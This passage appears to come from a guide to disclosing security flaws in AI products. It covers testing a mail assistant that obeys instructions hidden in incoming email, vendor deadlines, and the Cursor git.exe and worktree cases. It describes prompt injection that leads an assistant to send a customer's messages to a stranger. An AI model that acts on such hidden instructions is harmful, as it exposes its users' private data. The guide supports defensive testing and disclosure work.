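When the repair is in ordinary code, engineers can skip much of this testing. If the server is supposed to refuse to send private mail without the customer's consent, they can leave the model out of the test and issue the forbidden request directly, as a model fully controlled by the hidden text would. The code should refuse every time, whatever the hidden text contains. A few such tests on each exit are more informative than hundreds of test conversations with the model. They don't show that the list of exits is complete, so the variant search is still necessary. Easier testing is a practical reason to prefer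 limits in code to changes in the model's behaviour, apart from how well each works.

### Regression tests after each model update

In ordinary software, engineers run regression tests when they change the code. The mail assistant needs them more often, because its behaviour can change while the integrator's code stays the same. For example, the provider may release a new version of the model that follows instructions more readily. This helps customers, but it also helps attackers who hide instructions in email, and the existing filter may miss attacks that work only on the new version.

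The integrator should therefore run two sets of tests. Tests of the code's limits are quick and give a definite result, so they can run before every release, and any failure should stop the release. Tests of the model's behaviour involve chance and cost more, so they can run whenever the model, its hidden instructions or its connected tools change. If the provider offers dated versions of the model, the integrator can keep using the old one until the new one passes. If the provider changes the model without notice, the integrator has to test on a schedule, perhaps once a week.

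The number of trials determines how rare a flaw these tests can reliably detect. A run of 60 trials has a 95 per cent chance of catching a returning flaw that appears in 5 per cent of trials, but only a 45 per cent chance if it appears in 1 per cent. Combining clean trials from several weeks helps only if the model stayed the same throughout. The tests should also count how often the assistant obeys the hidden text, even when the limits in the code prevent a leak. If it obeyed the text in 20 of 60 summaries, up from two, the integrator would now be depending almost entirely on those limits.

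### Telling the people who built on the product

Other companies' products may have the same flaw as the mail assistant, for example if the integrator copied the assistant's design from the provider's sample code or sells its mail connector to others. Those companies need to know the cause, the affected versions, the change to make and a harmless way to test it. A notice that mentions only "security improvements" gives them no reason to check their own products. In the MCP dispute, the shared kit stayed as it was, so several companies had to repair their own applications, and each needed this information.

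Vendors disclosed little about their fixes in the Git cases. paddo read Claude Code's change notes from the first fix onwards and found no mention of Git or the trust screen in the relevant versions. paddo also found none of OpenAI's three CVE records among the advisories in Codex's repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor fixed a related flaw three days after Manifold reported it, then closed the report as informative and published no advisory. Without an advisory, users who delay updates had no way to learn that this one fixed a security flaw, and makers of similar agents were not alerted to check their own products.

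Before closing the case, the integrator should give the finder access to the repaired version and a short explanation of what changed. The finder already has a working test and probably a few ideas that weren't in the report. If any of these works on the repaired version, the integrator can fix the remaining flaw before publishing an advisory that shows everyone else where to look.

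## Rejection, silence and publication

A vendor may close a valid report, stop answering, or accept the report but not fix the problem. The finder then has to decide how long to keep trying in private and how much to tell the public while the product is still vulnerable.

### From a closed report to a publication date

Suppose the integrator had closed the mail-assistant report after a week as "expected behaviour". The finder should first ask which premise the integrator rejects. If the integrator doubts that the leak happens with default settings, the finder can run another batch of trials with memory on. If the integrator thinks the product is out of scope, more trials won't help, and the finder needs to quote the policy line that covers the product.

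The finder should reply to a rejection once, addressing the stated reason and supplying the missing evidence. Repeating the argument takes up the triage staff's time and rarely changes the decision.

If the integrator uses a bounty platform, the finder can then ask the platform to review the closure. The platform's staff can correct a triage mistake, but they can't make the vendor fix anything.

Finders can next turn to a coordinator. CERT/CC takes requests through an online form, but warns in *An Overview of the Coordination Process* that it may decline valid reports because their severity is low or it lacks the staff. Finders who want the American agency CISA to act have had to use its new platform, VINCE-NT, since 17 November 2026, according to CERT/CC. European countries have their own coordinators. Luxembourg's, CIRCL, describes itself in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD)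 Policy* as a trusted intermediary between finders and vendors.

Finally, the finder tells the integrator the date of publication and what could change it. The whole sequence might look like this.

| Date | Finder's action |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2026 | Reports the leak |
| 20 November | Asks which premise the integrator rejects, a day after it closed the report |
| 27 November | Sends the missing trials |
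| 4 December | Asks the platform to review the closure |
| 14 December | Asks CERT/CC to coordinate |
| 4 January 2027 | Tells the integrator that publication will follow on 10 February |
| 10 February | Publishes, 90 days after the report |

If CERT/CC took the case and wrote to the integrator on 14 December, it would usually publish on 28 January. The finder should then let CERT/CC set a single publication date for everyone.

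### Current deadlines

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are exploiting the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing an established standard. It negotiates other dates with vendors when necessary.

Google Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to repair a flaw. If a vendor does so in time, the team waits up to 30 more days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. A vendor can ask for up to 14 extra days, in which case the details appear on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. Google concedes that this may be too short for a vendor to produce an update, but considers it long enough to publish advice such as switching off a service. Other organisations allow more time. The *Vulnerability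 Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, gives vendors 120 days to repair a flaw or publish an advisory.

Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of sending it. According to CyberScoop, the announcement lists the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. Willis (2025), who announced the policy, explained that a patch one company gives another protects nobody until users install it in the finished product. The same gap can exist between a model's provider and an integrator. A finder can make the same kind of announcement, which puts some pressure on the vendor without telling attackers how the flaw works.

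According to Google Project Zero's public table, by 3 November 2026 vendors had resolved 57 of the reports it sent them this year. The median repair time was 42 days, and only three repairs took more than 90. A strict 45-day deadline would have expired before the repair in 28 cases. Another six reports were past their deadline and still open, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. Most of these reports concern phones, operating systems and software that decodes images, so the figures are weak evidence of how long repairs to AI assistants take.

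### Whether these deadlines suit hosted AI

The usual deadlines allow time to write, test and distribute a patch. A company that hosts its product can skip most of the distribution, and CERT/CC observes that it can often get a fix to most customers quickly. But it may still take a long time to decide what to change. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, yet it needed about five months for EchoLeak and eight for CoSnitch.

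A single deadline can therefore be too long for the first precaution and too short for the full repair. The integrator could switch off automatic sending in an afternoon, while retraining the underlying model might take the provider months. The finder can set a separate date for each, such as seven days to stop the leak or warn customers and 90 days for a lasting repair. Seven days is Google's deadline for flaws under attack. A finder with no evidence of an attack can only request it.

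Some harmful behaviour can't be limited quickly. If a pharmacy's chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose, removing one permission won't help, and the provider may need to retrain the model. The finder can still publish a warning and the measured error rate at the deadline, because patients can check the dose elsewhere. The finder can keep prompts that would help an attacker private for longer, as happens under the secrecy agreements for some jailbreaks.

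Project Zero's extra 30 days serve little purpose once a company has patched a hosted product, unless other companies' products share the flaw. The Hacker News reported that four of the eight GitSpawn flaws were still unpatched when Manifold Security published them, between 43 and 67 days after reporting them. Waiting for the slowest vendor would have left users of every product without a warning, but publishing early exposed users of the four unpatched products.

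### Mindgard's report to Cursor

The AI security company Mindgard waited much longer. In December 2025 it found that, on opening a project in Windows, Cursor looked for the Git program in several places, including the project's own folder. If an attacker had put a program called git.exe there, Cursor ran it without asking, with the user's permissions, and kept rerunning it while the project stayed open. The flaw didn't involve a language model. Mindgard demonstrated it with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator.

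Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, written by Aaron Portnoy, says Mindgard wrote to the address in Cursor's security.txt file on 15 December and received no confirmation. It then asked publicly for a contact. The Hacker News (2026) gives the rest of the chronology. About a month after the first message, Cursor's security chief explained that an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's private HackerOne programme. Mindgard resubmitted the report there, and the programme closed it the next day as informative and out of scope. Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report and reproduced the flaw, and on 20 January HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April and got no answer.

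Cursor was handling other reports during this time. On 13 February it published an advisory for another Git flaw, which a different company had reported. Three days later, Mindgard asked about its own report and got no reply.

Mindgard published everything on 14 July 2026, 211 days after the first report. A 90-day deadline would have fallen on 15 March, or on 20 April if counted from the day HackerOne confirmed delivery. Portnoy had run the Zero Day Initiative, a large programme that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors. He called full disclosure "the nuclear option" and said it was for cases where everything else had failed.

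Cursor replied the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). The company said that customers decide which repositories to open, and that its bounty generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious content already being in the repository. It recommended turning on Workspace Trust, a feature it shares with Visual Studio Code, and pointed out that the flaw affected only Windows and one exact file name. It also accepted responsibility for failing to "close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner".

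Cursor's argument about customers is fair when somebody connects a tool they have reason to distrust, but it is weaker here, because developers often open a folder to find out whether they can trust it. A test could have settled the point about Workspace Trust. Mindgard's write-up doesn't cover the setting, and The Hacker News notes that the answer depends on whether Cursor searched for Git before or after checking for trust. In June the security company Cymulate had reported that GitHub's Copilot CLI got this order wrong and ran a planted git.exe before the trust prompt appeared.

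The Hacker News (2025) quoted the security company Oasis in September as saying that Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust switched off by default. If that was still true in 2026, most people who had never looked for the setting lacked the recommended protection.

In August Cursor updated its statement. The editor now finds Git itself, runs it from a checked location and rejects any copy in the open folder. Cursor told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

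### The flaw Cursor fixed in three days

Manifold's report about Cursor's command-line agent, sent on 20 July 2026, went very differently. The agent can work in a *worktree*, a separate copy of the project that keeps it away from the developer's own files. When it created one, it ran a set-up command from a file in the repository before asking the user to trust the folder. The command also ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had switched it on.

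| | Planted git.exe | Worktree set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Mindgard | Manifold |
| Reported to Cursor | 15 December 2025 | 20 July 2026 |
| Repair | Date disputed; Cursor recommends 3.13.25 or later | 23 July, for the command that ran before the trust prompt |
| Cursor's verdict | Out of scope | Informative |
| Finder published | 14 July 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
| Cursor's public notice | Forum statement | No advisory |

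Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reports that Cursor closed the case six days after the repair and gave Manifold two reasons: the user had to clone or open an attacker's repository, and the report had not shown a way past Workspace Trust. Manifold answered that people use the product to open repositories. It added that the same condition had applied to CVE-2025-64109, an earlier Cursor flaw that received a CVE number and a severity score of 8.8.

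The second reason is hard to reconcile with the fix, which made the command wait until the user accepts the trust prompt. Cursor may have meant that nobody had bypassed the prompt after a user declined it, but before the fix, the command ran before users had a chance to decline.

A company can reasonably fix a flaw that its bounty doesn't pay for. It should decide separately whether to publish an advisory, based on whether users of older versions are at risk. In this case they were, and Manifold said the sandbox problem remained even in current versions.

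### Whether publication caused the repair

It is unclear whether Cursor ignored Mindgard for seven months and acted only when the story became public. The Hacker News reported after publication that no patch existed, but the latest version Mindgard had tested was 3.2.16, on 30 April, and Cursor had released the later version 3.11 by 10 July. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, says Cursor repaired the flaw shortly before Mindgard published. A customer's forum post cites press reports that a spokesperson dated the repair to 13 July. Yet It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quotes a spokesperson as telling Dark Reading, "I can confirm we are addressing this", which suggests the repair was unfinished. Cursor's statement of 15 July does not mention a repair.

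Testing each release after 3.2.16 on the same prepared folder would identify the first safe version, but not Cursor's motive. If Cursor changed the code on 13 July, it might have heard that publication was coming, reacted to Cymulate's article in June, or finished work it had planned for months. Even a fix made after 14 July could have been under way before then. Only Cursor's internal records would show when an engineer started work on the problem and why.

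The Manifold case doesn't settle the question either. Cursor repaired the flaw within three days of a private report, so publication isn't always necessary. But Manifold sent its report less than a week after Cursor had publicly promised to improve its process, and the criticism may have made the company respond faster.

Google Project Zero (2019) provides some evidence on deadlines. It compared reports about the same target over seven years and found that one vendor responded 40 per cent faster. Another vendor doubled how often it released security updates. The team had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so vendors had good reason to take it seriously. However, the team chose both examples, which support its own policy, and the vendors may have improved for other reasons too. Firm deadlines probably help, but this evidence is of little use in judging whether the finder also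 needs to publish a working attack.

### Publishing before there is a fix

The main argument for publishing is that users can protect themselves only from a danger they know about. Without Cursor's help, its Windows users could open unfamiliar repositories in a disposable virtual machine, and companies could block programs from running inside project folders. Customers could also check whether they were exposed. The customer who wrote on Cursor's forum had tested a recent version and found that it no longer ran the planted program.

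Attackers may already know about the flaw. A very similar one affected Git Credential Manager in 2020, and its finders also demonstrated it with a renamed calculator. Cymulate had described the same weakness in several AI tools a month before Mindgard published. Staying silent in July would therefore have protected users only from attackers who had missed both earlier disclosures.

Publication also helps attackers, who read vulnerability reports more attentively than most users do. Many Cursor users will never have seen Mindgard's article, and for them publication increased the danger until they updated. If the vendor turns out to have been days from a fix, the finder can't withdraw the published attack. And a vendor under sudden pressure may block only the published example.

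Which of these arguments is stronger depends on what users need to know. For Cursor, a useful warning had to mention a program called git.exe in the project folder, which was nearly the whole attack, so Mindgard could have held back very little without making the warning useless. Customers of the mail assistant, however, can turn off automatic summaries without seeing the hidden text, so publishing it would mainly save attackers some work.

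Publication was justified after HackerOne had reproduced the flaw and Cursor had left three requests unanswered. Mindgard could have published a warning in the spring, when the usual deadlines had passed, and spared users several months of exposure to a danger they didn't know about.

### What the advisory should contain

A finder who publishes without the vendor has to supply everything the vendor's advisory would normally contain. Sending the integrator a draft a week before publication gives it a last chance to correct mistakes or state its position. If the integrator never repaired the mail assistant, the finder's advisory could look like the following example, whose details are again invented.

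| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | A stranger who sends one email can receive text from a customer's other messages. |
| Affected versions | Example Mail Assistant 4.2, website, default settings. Last tested on 8 February 2027. Other versions not tested. |
| Cause | The assistant appears to treat text in a stranger's email as instructions, and it can send mail without asking. |
| Defences | Turn off automatic summaries. Withdrawing the permission to send and blocking remote images stops the tested leaks, but a stranger could still plant false statements in a summary. |
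| Timeline | Reported 12 November 2026. Closed 19 November. New evidence sent 27 November. Date of publication announced 4 January 2027. |
| Vendor's position | "Expected behaviour." The company did not comment on a draft of this advisory. |
| Withheld | The hidden text and the test messages. Companies with similar products can request them. |

Details about versions need particular care. Mindgard wrote that the flaw remained in the latest version it had tested but didn't name the version, so The Hacker News had to ask. Its article also gives the number of versions Cursor had released since the report as more than 197 in one place and more than 70 in another. Neither slip affects the finding, but a vendor can use such errors to cast doubt on the rest of the account.

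Defences should work against more than the finder's example. Mindgard advised companies to block programs by their location rather than by the file's fingerprint, since an attacker can easily produce a file with a different fingerprint. If the only defence is to stop using the product, the advisory should say so. CERT/CC did this in 2004 when it advised people to use a different browser, which caused controversy.

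How much detail to withhold depends on how many people are exposed, how easily they can protect themselves, and how much work the detail would save an attacker. The finder can release more once most users have the fix. If signs of a real attack appear before then, the finder should publish the defences at once and tell the vendor, which may have its own legal duty to inform the authorities.

### Who assigns a CVE number

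A finder doesn't need the vendor's agreement to get a CVE number. If the vendor is authorised to issue numbers for its own products, the finder normally asks it first. Otherwise another authorised organisation can assign one, and MITRE handles cases that nobody else covers.

Cursor's flaws illustrate two of these routes. The Git flaw of February 2026 received its number through GitHub, and GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) lists 2.5 as the fixed version. For Mindgard's finding, VulnCheck reserved CVE-2026-63093 on 15 July, the day after Mindgard published it, and released the record two days later. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10.

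An outside organisation can describe a flaw without knowing which versions have it. When VulnCheck last updated the record on 28 July, it named only 3.2.16 and marked all other versions as affected by default. The notice on VulnCheck's own website lists 3.2.16 and earlier as affected. A customer with version 3.11 would be affected according to the record but apparently safe according to the notice. Cursor could have resolved the contradiction with one line naming the first fixed version.

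Hosted products can receive CVE numbers too. Under the CVE Program's rules since 2024, assigning organisations should not refuse a number solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. A record can be tagged to show that the product exists only as a hosted service. EchoLeak received a number even though Microsoft's repair needed no action from customers. In practice, a vendor that issues its own numbers has a good deal of discretion, so similar flaws in two hosted assistants may not both appear in the catalogue.

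The rules suit an AI flaw best when there is an identifiable product and a clear security effect. The GitHub record fits easily, even though the attack begins with prompt injection, because the agent could write to settings that Cursor should have protected. The mail assistant's leak would qualify for the same reason, but a chatbot's wrong painkiller dose would not. A jailbreak is a borderline case, and the catalogue has no good way to record that a model gives forbidden answers in 8 per cent of trials. Versions are also difficult to record, because a provider may change a hosted model without renaming it. The record can then at best give the dates between which the flaw was present.

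### Repairs without a public record

CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the joint guidance from July, calls for vendors to set up a process for assigning CVE numbers. According to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*, the guidance also calls for machine-readable public advisories, and for CVE numbers even when a vendor finds the vulnerability itself.

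In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a Cursor customer described the problems caused by not having either. The customer's security team had stopped the company's use of Cursor after the news broke. The team wanted a statement from the vendor before lifting the ban, since most security reviews don't accept press articles. Cursor replied with a link to its forum post. The post implied that Cursor was relying on Workspace Trust, but the customer's own test suggested that Cursor had changed how it finds Git, so the customer asked which was true. The question wasn't answered until the August update.

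Cursor was harmed too, because a customer who wanted to keep using its product could not show that it was safe. Companies that track their software by CVE number also can't find old, vulnerable copies if the flaw has no number. A hosted assistant has no old copies, but customers may still need to search their records for earlier leaks, and they won't know to look if the company fixes the flaw without announcing it.
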